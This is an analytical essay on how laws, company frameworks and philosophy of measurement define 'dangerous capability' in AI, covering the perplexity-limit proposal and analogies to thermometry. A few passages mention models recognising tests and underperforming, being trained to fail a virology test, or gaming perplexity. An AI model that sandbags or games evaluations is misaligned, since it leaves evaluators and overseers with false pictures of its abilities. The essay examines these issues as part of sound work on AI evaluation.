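European lawmakers chose a broader definition, with no threshold for deaths or financial damage. The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Read literally, this standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so an older model could fall below it while remaining just as useful to an attacker.

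The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes the definition more specific by naming four systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, including by making them much easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by making them much easier for malicious actors.
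- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess these four and also look for others. To help them, the code lists 14 capabilities and ten propensities as possible sources of risk. The capabilities range from automating AI research to using tools, which almost every recent model can do. A model with a listed capability therefore warrants investigation but isn't necessarily dangerous.

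Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote its *Safety & Security Chapter* over nine months, according to their statement in the chapter. They revised it through several drafts. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that they refined the commitments and measures in response to comments on the previous version, while keeping the objectives.

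Providers must meet the AI Act's requirements whether or not they sign the voluntary code. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers. According to the Commission, the companies that signed the code have formed a taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, to apply it consistently. The taskforce could agree on how to treat particular cases even where the code's wording remains loose.

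The table shows how three events would fare under the definitions, assuming that a model made a material contribution to each.

| Event | California, and New York from 2027 | New York's 2025 bill | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical attack, with expert-level help from a model, kills 60 people | Included | Excluded, too few victims | Included |
| Hackers direct a model closely and cause $2 billion in damage | Excluded, people supervised the model | Excluded, people supervised the model | Included |
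| A campaign of targeted deception distorts an election but kills nobody and damages no property | Excluded | Excluded | Included |

A developer must also decide which of the risks covered by the EU definition are acceptable, and the code lets it write its own criteria. A broader definition therefore mainly expands the range of risks a developer must examine, with less effect on which ones it must prevent.

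### Two definitions in one company

A company can keep using a term in its own sense after a law has defined it. In a footnote to its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition", and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. It addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents.

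A chemical attack that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under California's law but probably not under Anthropic's voluntary policy. If an Anthropic employee says that a model poses no catastrophic risk, the listener has to know which document the employee means. The same problem arises at OpenAI, whose two frameworks use different levels of harm.

There is a reasonable case for keeping both definitions, because lawmakers need a line that a court can apply, while a company may want to focus its most expensive precautions on much larger disasters. But readers can mistake a statement that uses one definition for a statement that uses the other. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so companies have a practical reason to say which definition they mean.

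### What industry and international groups have agreed on

The Frontier Model Forum has found agreement on what to test. Its report covers weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research, and says some developers also test for deception. It describes three broad types of assessment but doesn't require any of them, stating that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". It lets each developer set the capability thresholds and decide what evidence is needed to show that a model is below them.

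*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and several government institutes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". The contributors agreed that researchers should measure how much models help would-be biological attackers and develop practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also called for clear, usable red lines for loss of control, but left both the thresholds and the red lines undefined.

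The same document shows that a settled definition doesn't guarantee action. Its contributors consider the science on sexual images of children and similar abuse comparatively mature, and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles.

The international network of government AI institutes, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024, agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve a range of interested groups. Its members have also tested models together. These principles help institutes compare their work, but two institutes could follow all of them and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

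Other international groups divide the subject differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November report for the World Internet Conference by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026), lists five areas of risk: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social effects, and catastrophic and existential risks. It places "the proliferation of dangerous capabilities" in the last of these, although many developers would also use the phrase for ordinary criminal misuse. It defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed amount of computing power, whereas California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model that reached frontier capability with less computing power could therefore meet the report's definition but not California's.

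*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of problem: those where experts disagree, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where organisations don't carry out what everyone accepts. The missing thresholds are mostly a problem of the first kind, so a regulator could require every company to use the same threshold without resolving the disagreement among experts.

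### The perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

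Language models process text in short pieces called tokens. To measure perplexity, a tester takes a passage of *N* tokens and records the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. The formula is

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*)

where *p*ₙ is the probability for the last token in the passage. If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a floor below which perplexity could not fall.

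Such a measure is appealing because it is precise, takes few resources and is available throughout training. Companies would not have to agree on a threat model, a baseline or a group of volunteers. The Frontier Model Forum's report already recommends a modest version, in which developers measure perplexity on scientific or technical text to get information before benchmarks become useful.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

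Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and it can make the model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company whose model had reached the agreed limit on text prediction could use its computing power for reinforcement learning, making the model more dangerous while staying within the limit. A company could also deliberately make a model worse at predicting the chosen text while preserving its other skills.

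Even honest companies would have to agree on details that affect the result. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, 1 in 2⁶⁰⁰, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. Their per-token perplexities are 64 (2⁶) and 8 (2³), although they predicted the passage equally well. Measuring uncertainty per character would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use, because a model could predict novels well and virology papers badly.

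Kaplan's objections seem decisive against using perplexity as the only limit. They are weaker against using it as one of several triggers for further testing, because a sharp fall could still show that a new model needs a closer look. A limit on perplexity would also need some link to harm, since perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't measure what an attacker could do with it.

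OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore share a test and publish comparable scores while disagreeing about what the scores mean. Pinch and Bijker's example of the air tyre suggests one way the dispute could end. Companies might accept perplexity as a measure of how quickly general capability is advancing, and stop using it to judge how dangerous a model is. The definition of a dangerous capability would then remain as unsettled as before.

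### Is "dangerous capability" essentially contested?

Some disputes about a word may have no natural end. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people can reasonably argue forever about the proper use of concepts such as art and democracy. He gave seven conditions for such a concept:

1. It is appraisive, meaning that it credits something with a valued achievement.
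2. The achievement is internally complex.
3. People can describe the achievement differently by giving its parts different weight.
4. The concept is open, so changing circumstances can alter it in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and defends its own use against theirs.
6. All sides trace the concept to an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
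7. Continued competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement.

"Dangerous capability" meets the conditions about complexity, description and openness. It combines skill, actors, baselines and harms, which people weight differently. New models have also changed the concept in ways that were hard to predict. For example, they have made attacks without a human attacker a practical concern. The concept also meets the condition about rival uses, at least among specialists. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion within five months, and each published its reasons.

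It fits the appraisal condition only with an adjustment, because people use it to condemn, not to credit an achievement. This probably isn't a serious obstacle, since people can dispute what deserves blame as persistently as what deserves praise.

Gallie's exemplar condition is harder to meet. For democracy, he had in mind a long tradition of revolts and reforms that all sides claim to continue. The nearest equivalent for dangerous capabilities is the 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues, but companies add and drop entries without claiming that their versions are its true continuation. Nearly everyone counts helping a novice make a biological weapon as a dangerous capability, but this shared example is not an achievement that rivals are trying to continue.

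Evidence on the value of competition is mixed. Ziosi and colleagues list "productive disagreements" among their open problems, and rival tests of how much AI helps with biology have shown that knowledge, planning and laboratory work are separate abilities. But competition between companies can encourage each to choose the definition that burdens it least.

The concept therefore meets most of Gallie's conditions but not the ones he used to separate an essentially contested concept from a merely confused one. It may be better described as a new, partly evaluative concept with serious consequences for anyone who falls on the wrong side of it. Disagreement about how much risk to accept will probably last, but someone with authority can settle narrower parts of the definition, such as what counts as a novice or how many deaths are catastrophic.

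### Fixing a definition too early or too late

Defining dangerous capabilities involves a version of a policy dilemma described in the International AI Safety Report, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July 2025. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capability.

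An early definition can direct attention to the wrong risks. Once a law names certain risks, companies have a reason to build tests and hire staff for those and neglect others. Mistakes also become harder to correct as others copy the wording. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law requires no similar review of "catastrophic risk", so that definition's omission of closely supervised cyberattacks could last until a legislator takes it up. New York would then also have to change its law to keep the two states' definitions the same.

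Waiting to set a shared definition creates different problems. Until there is one, developers can choose their own, outsiders can't easily compare them, and a regulator has no clear basis for requiring a report. Lawmakers may also write the definition in the weeks after a disaster, when they are likely to focus too much on the most recent harm. If a capability spreads in the meantime through models that anyone can download, a better definition won't reverse the spread.

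Some parts of a definition go out of date faster than others. A harm defined by a number of deaths is unlikely to do so as models improve, so legislators can fix it early. A test score, a list of skills or an amount of computing power can become obsolete within months. California's law partly follows this division by fixing the harm and letting companies revise their thresholds. When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics who suspect a company of moving a threshold to suit its next model can then at least examine its stated reason.

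## Whether measurement can settle what a term means

Legislators can fix a definition by voting for it, even if it does not suit the danger they have in mind. Scientists have sometimes settled a term's meaning by measuring instead. For example, people once disagreed about what counted as equal steps of temperature, and experiments did much to end the disagreement. Philosophers still dispute how the experiments did this, and the answer bears on whether more testing could settle what "dangerous capability" means.

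### A concept as the procedure that measures it

The simplest view is that a term means the procedure used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Philosophers call this view operationalism, and they call a definition of a concept by its measurement procedure an operational definition.

Bridgman had practical reasons for thinking this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and the existing gauges broke down. He had to keep inventing new ones and ask what "pressure" meant where no gauge yet worked. He saw the same difficulty with length. People measure a goalpost with a ruler but measure the distance to the moon by timing light. Bridgman thought these were, strictly speaking, two concepts.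 He accepted one name for both as a convenience, provided that the two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both would work.

On this view, "able to troubleshoot virology experiments" would mean reaching a certain score on a certain test. Nobody could then argue about what the test measured. The view would also discourage people from treating a score on written questions as a measure of what novices can do in a laboratory.

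The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that every new procedure would create a new concept, whereas science tries to explain many facts with a few connected concepts. In AI testing, each change of prompt, time limit or scoring rule would create a new capability. Bridgman's partial answer was that two procedures might measure the same thing, but someone had to demonstrate it first. This is a sensible rule for AI tests too, and following it doesn't require believing that concepts are just procedures.

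The philosopher Donald Gillies emphasised a more serious objection, that a procedure can't be wrong if it defines the concept it measures. Suppose a developer trains a model to fail a virology test, but the model still gives users good advice about growing viruses. A strict operationalist would have to say that the model lacks the capability. That is unacceptable for safety testing, because people run the tests to learn about harm outside them. Bridgman later admitted that his statement about meaning was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

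### Operational definitions as provisional tools

The philosopher Uljana Feest thinks that most psychologists who used operational definitions never meant anything so strict. In her reading, they were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage of certain concepts" by naming the observable signs they would rely on. The psychologist Edward Tolman, for example, defined hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding. He didn't deny that hunger was a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment.

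*Concepts as Tools in the Experimental Generation of Knowledge in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Feest, 2010) treats concepts as tools for studying things that researchers don't yet understand. Its main example is implicit memory, which affects people's responses without their consciously remembering anything. In an interview, *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart* (Sutton, 2025), Feest explains that the concept arose when people, under some conditions, did badly on ordinary memory tests but well on priming tests, which measure how earlier exposure affects later responses. Researchers inferred a distinct kind of memory, although at first they knew little about it beyond the test results. They could then use priming tests to learn more, and what they learned could lead to other tests.

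An operational definition of this kind can be wrong and still useful. Anthropic's automated research tasks were similar, since failing them showed that a model was below the company's threshold, but passing them didn't show that it was above it.

Feest's account suits research better than regulation, because a psychologist can keep a rough definition for years until a better one appears. Feest also points out that a result can replicate and still be misleading, because the same uncontrolled factor may have affected every run. Researchers therefore need a way to tell whether a new definition improves on the old one. Philosophers often study this problem through the history of the thermometer.

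### The coordination problem

To make a simple thermometer, someone marks the height of a liquid in a tube at the freezing and boiling points of water, labels the marks 0 and 100, and divides the space between them into equal parts. The reading is

T = 100 × (h − h₀) / (h₁₀₀ − h₀)

where h is the current height of the liquid, and h₀ and h₁₀₀ are its heights at the two marks. The formula guarantees that all such thermometers agree at 0 and 100. Between those points, it gives the right temperature only if the liquid rises by the same amount for every degree.

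Different liquids don't expand in the same way. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang compares three of them in his book *Inventing Temperature*. His figures also appear in a set of lecture notes on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Finding out which is right, if any of them is, leads into a circle:

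1. Investigators want to measure a quantity X, here temperature.
2. They can't observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, here the height of a liquid.
3. The inference needs a rule that connects the two, X = f(Y).
4. To test the rule, they would need to know both X and Y, but they have no way to find X without already relying on such a rule.

This is the coordination problem. Chang calls it the problem of nomic measurement, because the rule in step 3 is a law ("nomos" in Greek).

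People who test AI models face a similar circular problem. They want to know how much a model would help a real attacker, but they observe a test score. They need a rule for inferring that help from the score, for instance that a model as good as a specialist at troubleshooting will double novices' chances of making a virus. To check the rule, they would need to know how much models help real attackers, and their only evidence of that comes from other tests and a few incidents.

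### Convention, reality or coherence

An operationalist would say the three thermometers measure three different temperatures. Conventionalists think people have to choose a standard. The physicist Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there was no fact about which liquid expanded most evenly, because "equal steps of temperature" had no definite meaning until people chose a standard liquid. Some conventionalists would accept any choice, while others prefer the one that makes the laws of physics simplest.

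The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a similar argument about length. People assume that a measuring rod stays the same length when they move it. No experiment could refute this, since a force that stretched everything equally would be undetectable. Reichenbach concluded that this assumption was a rule for using the word "length" and was neither true nor false.

Conventionalism fits the choice of 50 deaths in California's law fairly well, because lawmakers needed a number and several would have worked. It is less convincing for thermometry, where it makes the choice of standards look more arbitrary than it was. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, objects that scientists chose their standards after detailed experiments and usually built new standards on old ones.

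Realists believe that temperature exists independently of anyone's methods, so at most one of the three thermometers can be right at the midpoint. This explains how scientists talk about error, which is the difference between a reading and the true value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, it also explains why different methods often give similar results, since they respond to the same facts. But nobody can compare a reading directly with the true temperature.

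Coherentists, including Chang and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, accept the circle but deny that it prevents progress. In their view, scientists work out what temperature is while working out how to measure it, adjusting each answer in light of the other. A new standard is better if it makes instruments, theories and results fit together more closely. Chang doesn't think this better fit shows that scientists are getting closer to the truth.

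### Epistemic iteration, step by step

Chang's name for this process is epistemic iteration. Investigators start from an imperfect standard and use the results to correct it. For temperature, the process went roughly as follows:

1. **Touch.** People sorted things into hotter and colder by how they felt.
2. **Thermoscopes.** Investigators noticed that fluids usually expanded when things felt hotter, and they built devices that showed the expansion without a numbered scale. Their first reason to trust these devices was that the results roughly matched touch.
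3. **Correcting touch.** A cave can feel cooler in summer than in winter, but a thermoscope shows that it is warmer in summer. Investigators trusted the thermoscope, because it gave more consistent results from person to person and place to place.
4. **Fixed points.** To compare devices, investigators needed events that always happened at the same temperature. Boiling water was less reliable than they had hoped, because the reading varied with the shape and material of the vessel. They had to specify the conditions more carefully.
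5. **Numbered scales.** With two fixed points, they could divide the space between them into degrees. They could then see how far one liquid differed from another.

Investigators first trusted thermoscopes on the evidence of touch, then used them to show that touch was sometimes wrong. These steps were consistent because touch was accurate enough to justify that initial trust without being right every time.

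Choosing between the liquids took much longer. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published a test that used mixtures of hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should reach a temperature halfway between the two. De Luc used a scale of 80 degrees, so the correct reading was 40. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2. He concluded that mercury was the best.

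The test assumed that warming the water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton rejected this assumption, and his theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. A rival theory, held by René-Just Haüy, implied that they were cooler. Investigators had to settle this dispute before they could use the mixtures to choose a thermometer, but they needed a good thermometer to settle it.

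In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tried a test that depended on much less theory. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he changed how they were made. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer of ordinary glass read 354°C and one of crystal read 360.5°C. With air thermometers, changing the density of the air altered the reading by no more than about 0.3°C, so Regnault chose air for temperatures above 100°C.

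Regnault relied on what Chang calls the principle of single value, which is that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation. If two thermometers of one type disagree, at least one must be wrong, whatever heat turns out to be. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that Regnault had shown that air thermometers were more consistent, not that they were correct. He was also fortunate to get a clear result, because several types of thermometer might have passed his test and still disagreed with one another, or all of them might have failed.

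Testers of AI models could copy Regnault's method without agreeing on what counts as dangerous. They could change the order of the answers, replace the questions with equally difficult ones, or have another laboratory repeat the test. If a model's score changes a lot, the test isn't a reliable measure of any stable ability. Even if the score stays the same, the test may measure the wrong thing. For example, a quiz on textbook virology could give the same result every time and reveal very little about whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

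### A realist reply

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts this history but thinks coherentists draw too sceptical a conclusion from it. He argues that successful measurement has two features that people can't produce simply by adjusting their ideas to fit together.

One is convergence, when methods that rely on different theories give the same value. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from the random movement of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron by studying oil drops, then divided the charge of a mole of electrons by that figure. In modern values, that is about 96,485 coulombs divided by 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, or 6.02 × 10²³. The random movement that Perrin used as evidence was only a source of error for Millikan,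 but their results were similar.

The other feature is precision, meaning that repeated measurements give nearly the same result. Early measurements of Avogadro's number were good to two or three significant figures, Millikan's of 1911 to four, and those of 2014 to at least nine. Isaac argues that scientists couldn't have achieved this precision unless there was something stable to measure. The distance between 44 and 50 is fixed before anyone uses the numbers for temperature, so nobody can make two readings closer by redefining a word. But people can choose whether to change a category, as astronomers could when they found objects that made Pluto look less like a planet.

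Isaac concludes that successful measurements identify "fixed points" in the world, such as the boiling point of water, that will remain even if scientists abandon their theory of what temperature is.

Coherentists can cite atomic clocks in response. International time is a weighted average of many clocks, and a clock gets more weight if it has agreed well with past averages. In an earlier study, Tal argued that the resulting stability consists primarily of knowledge about how the clocks behave. Isaac replies that the clocks couldn't agree so closely if nature didn't behave regularly, and that scientists also check them against caesium atoms.

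Isaac has the stronger argument about Avogadro's number, but his reply is of limited use for AI. A capability threshold is a category, and companies can redraw it when a model comes close. Scores are numbers, but equal differences between them don't always reflect equal improvements. A rise from 40% to 50% on a benchmark may take a much smaller improvement than a rise from 85% to 95% if the remaining questions are much harder. Isaac also notes that every method of finding Avogadro's number relied on the assumption that matter consists of particles, so their agreement supports the number but not the assumption. Similarly, five biology tests could agree closely and all be misleading if their designers assumed that attackers mainly lack knowledge when they actually lack materials.

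### Could testing settle "dangerous capability" in the same way?

Someone who hopes that it could might argue as follows:

1. There is a stable quantity for the tests to measure.
2. The tests are independent, so their agreement is evidence and not just a shared mistake.
3. When tests disagree, investigators can trace the disagreement to a fault in one of the instruments.
4. People who use the definition will accept the correction.
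5. Therefore, repeated testing will gradually correct the definition until people agree on it.

Although all four premises were close enough to true for temperature, none is fully true for dangerous capabilities, and some are closer to true than others.

### Is there a stable quantity?

Water boiled at the same temperature for De Luc as for Regnault if the pressure and the vessel were the same. This let later investigators check earlier results. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so a test may become reliable only after the models it was built for are no longer in use.

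Testers can partly solve this problem by keeping an old model, with the same parameters and software, and running every new test on it. The old model serves as a fixed point, as boiling water does for thermometers, and may be easier to reproduce. Testers can repeatedly measure its dispositions, such as how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get harder.

Uplift is less stable because it also depends on the baseline. Suppose researchers run the same trial with the same model in 2025 and 2027. In 2025, 4% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 12% succeed with the model. By 2027, online guides have improved, and the figures are 8% and 14%. The same model tripled the success rate in the first trial but raised it by only 75% in the second, and both results can be correct.

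There may also be no single quantity to measure. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt use the term "Ballung concepts", from the German for a cluster, for ideas such as poverty and social exclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think these concepts have too many aspects for one scale to capture without losing some of their meaning, and that researchers should use several measures. Biological uplift seems to be such a concept, since tests of knowledge, planning and laboratory work gave such different results. Better measurement might therefore lead people to replace "dangerous capability" with several narrower terms instead of agreeing on one definition.

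### Are the tests independent?

An AI model can change because of the tests used to measure it, whereas mercury expanded in the same way after scientists chose it for thermometers. Training a model on tasks that resemble a test may raise its score more than the underlying ability. The score can also be too low if the developer has removed only the knowledge that the test covers, or if the model recognises the test and underperforms.

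Many of the tests also share written questions as a format, rely on the same small group of specialists and start from threat models that companies have borrowed from one another. This makes agreement among them weaker evidence. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and the second and third tests add no information.

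Testers can make their methods more independent. They can keep questions secret from developers and build tests from material that appeared after a model's training, as OpenAI did for Astra with 20 recently discovered software flaws. A laboratory trial with novices can go wrong in different ways from a written test, so agreement between the two would be more informative than agreement between two sets of questions. Using several similar benchmarks doesn't provide this independence.

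### Can testers trace a disagreement to its cause?

Regnault could change the glass in a thermometer and keep everything else the same. Testers can sometimes vary a single factor in a similar way, for instance by randomly assigning people to use a model a little or a lot.

Other disagreements have more possible causes. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. Suppose a model scores higher than specialists on a written test, but novices who use it do no better in the laboratory. The cause could be the written test, the novices' questions, the size of the trial or the manual skill that the tasks required. Further experiments could separate these explanations, but they would take months and a great deal of money.

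Researchers can't run the most direct check, which would be to give people a model and ask them to carry out an attack. They can compare substitute tasks with one another, as Regnault compared thermometers, but all the substitutes might leave out the same part of the real task. Hacking can be tested more directly, because researchers can build a realistic network and watch a model attack it.

Some disagreements, such as the one about whether partial progress counts as uplift, don't come from the instruments at all.

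### Will people accept the correction?

Physicists wanted a common temperature scale, and most of them had little to lose if air thermometers replaced mercury ones. But an AI company may have to delay a product if a better test shows that its threshold was too lenient. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level, which shows that a company can accept an unwelcome result under a definition it wrote. Accepting that the definition itself is wrong goes further, and correcting it in California or New York could require a new law.

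People may reject a correction out of self-interest, but also because they disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for a model's benefits. Suppose a flawless trial shows that a model raises novices' chance of making a pathogen from 0.1% to 0.3%. A vaccine researcher who relies on the model might consider this an acceptable risk, while an official responsible for preventing epidemics might not. Another trial wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the measurement.

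The most serious weakness in the argument from thermometry is that calling a capability "dangerous" involves a value judgement. Researchers can partly address moving baselines, shared test designs and unexplained disagreements, but they can't remove the value judgement without changing what the term means, because part of what people mean by "dangerous" is that the risk is bad enough to need precautions. Tal similarly doubts that repeated testing could standardise measures of well-being as it standardised physical measures, because ethical considerations help determine whether a measure of well-being is a good one, and they vary with the situation.

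### Temperature and quality of life

Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, compares temperature with quality of life, which medical researchers often measure with questionnaires. For temperature, epistemic iteration eventually produced a theory of heat and definite values. Following the philosopher Leah McClimans, Cupples argues that nobody can standardise the meaning of quality of life in this way, because people understand the concept imperfectly and new situations keep raising questions about it.

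Suppose a patient says illness limits her hobbies "quite a bit" because she can no longer play tennis. A month later she answers "a little" because she has taken up painting. The second answer might reflect a real improvement in her life or lowered expectations. A researcher who fixes the meaning of the question in advance has to decide which, and may overlook something that matters to the patient.

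More research on quality of life won't make everyone care about the same things, and patients who value different activities aren't making a mistake that a better questionnaire would correct. Temperature also seemed unclear in 1750, though, and some of the uncertainty about quality of life may likewise exist because the field is young.

In a definition of dangerous capability, a phrase such as "finds unknown flaws in this network within a day" can have a standard meaning, much as "boils at this pressure" can. "Severe harm" is more like "quality of life", because people can reasonably disagree about which losses matter most, and new technology may create harms that nobody had considered. The comparison is inexact because a patient's own view of her life is part of her quality of life, whereas an attacker's view doesn't help determine what is dangerous. The views that matter are mainly those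 of the people who would bear the risk or lose the benefits.

Companies and regulators can't leave the meaning of a term open indefinitely, since they have to decide whether to release particular models. They could fix a definition for one round of testing, which would give testers a stable target, and then ask specialists, trial participants and members of the public what it had missed so that it could be revised.

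### Which parts of a definition measurement can correct

A definition of a dangerous capability combines several choices, and test results affect some of them more than others.

| Part of the definition | What a test result might show | Can measurement correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bottleneck that holds attackers back | Novices with excellent written plans still fail in the laboratory | Yes |
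| The skills grouped under one name | Models that do well on knowledge do badly at helping people plan | Yes |
| The sign that testers look for | Scores change when the answers appear in a different order | Yes |
| The people who receive help | Biology graduates gain far more than computer science graduates | Partly |
| The baseline | Uplift is large compared with the tools of 2021 and small compared with today's | Partly |
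| How much uplift is too much | A model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% | No |
| Which harms count, and how severe they must be | A model could help disrupt an election without killing anyone | No |

In the rows marked "partly", measurement can show that a phrase covers very different cases. If biology graduates gain ten times as much from a model as computer science graduates do, "basic technical background" is too broad to be useful, and the drafters should divide it. The result doesn't determine which group the threshold should cover, because that choice depends on how many people in each group might attempt an attack, which is another factual question, and on how much protection people want.

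Results can influence what people decide even where the table has "no". Suppose a company's rule treats any doubling of novices' success as dangerous, and trials show that the rule would have restricted every model of the past two years, including several that caused no known harm. Many people would want to relax the rule. Someone more worried about a single catastrophe could accept the same results and still keep it, because two years without a disaster is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in fifty years.

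## Whether concepts can improve before explanations do

If biology graduates gain much more from a model than computer scientists do, a threshold that separates the two groups seems better than one that treats them alike, even if nobody can yet explain the difference. Philosophers of science use the term "conceptual progress" for improvements in a field's concepts. They disagree about what makes one concept better than another and about whether concepts can improve before explanations do.

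### Four kinds of progress

*Scientific Progress* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that "progress" is an evaluative word, unlike "change" or "development". Going from A to B is progress only if B is better by some standard. A company that rewords a threshold therefore needs an argument to show that the new wording is an improvement.

De Benedetto (2025), in *Conceptual Progress in Science*, treats conceptual progress as one of several ways in which science can improve. In research on AI and hacking, for example, the different kinds might look like this:

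- **Empirical progress:** researchers learn how many software flaws a model finds.
- **Theoretical progress:** they develop a better general theory of which tasks are hard for models.
- **Conceptual progress:** they start to distinguish finding a flaw from exploiting it.
- **Explanatory progress:** they become able to say correctly why the model finds some flaws and misses others.

De Benedetto thinks conceptual progress can happen without empirical or theoretical progress, and vice versa. Conceptual progress therefore matters most in young fields, such as research on dangerous capabilities, where rival schools share few results.

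On Dellsén's account in *Scientific Progress*, science makes progress precisely when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than before. Someone who grasps an explanation can work out what would happen if the conditions were different, which takes more than memorising it.

Dellsén's main example is Albert Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the random movement of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein showed that if heat is the motion of molecules, the molecules should make small particles move enough to be seen under a microscope. Many physicists still doubted that molecules existed, and Einstein wrote that he had too little information to judge whether this was the movement others had reported. He therefore knew neither that the theory was true nor that the phenomenon was real. Dellsén still counts the work as progress because the explanation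 was correct.

Dellsén contrasts this with the medieval scholar Nicole Oresme, who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory of how it did so would not have been progress, since goat's blood doesn't split diamonds. Knowledge without understanding isn't enough for progress either. Counting the grains of sand on a beach would establish a new fact but hardly improve anyone's understanding.

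Dellsén also separates making progress from promoting it. More funding promotes progress but isn't itself progress in understanding. A strict reader of Dellsén would say that a better definition also only promotes progress until it helps someone explain or predict something. De Benedetto counts the better concept as progress in its own right. In two of his examples, the new concept seems to have arrived before much of the explanation.

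### Implicit memory and national well-being

Most memory tests ask people to recall or recognise something. By the end of the 1970s, psychologists had evidence that some people with severe amnesia, who did very badly on such tests, were still affected by recent experiences they couldn't remember. Suppose a researcher shows a patient a list of words that includes "elephant". An hour later, the patient doesn't remember seeing a list, but completes "ele...ant" more easily than a fragment of a word that wasn't on the list. Schacter, Chiu and Ochsner (1993) describe other tasks that show the same effect, such as choosing the preferred item from a pair or reading upside-down text.

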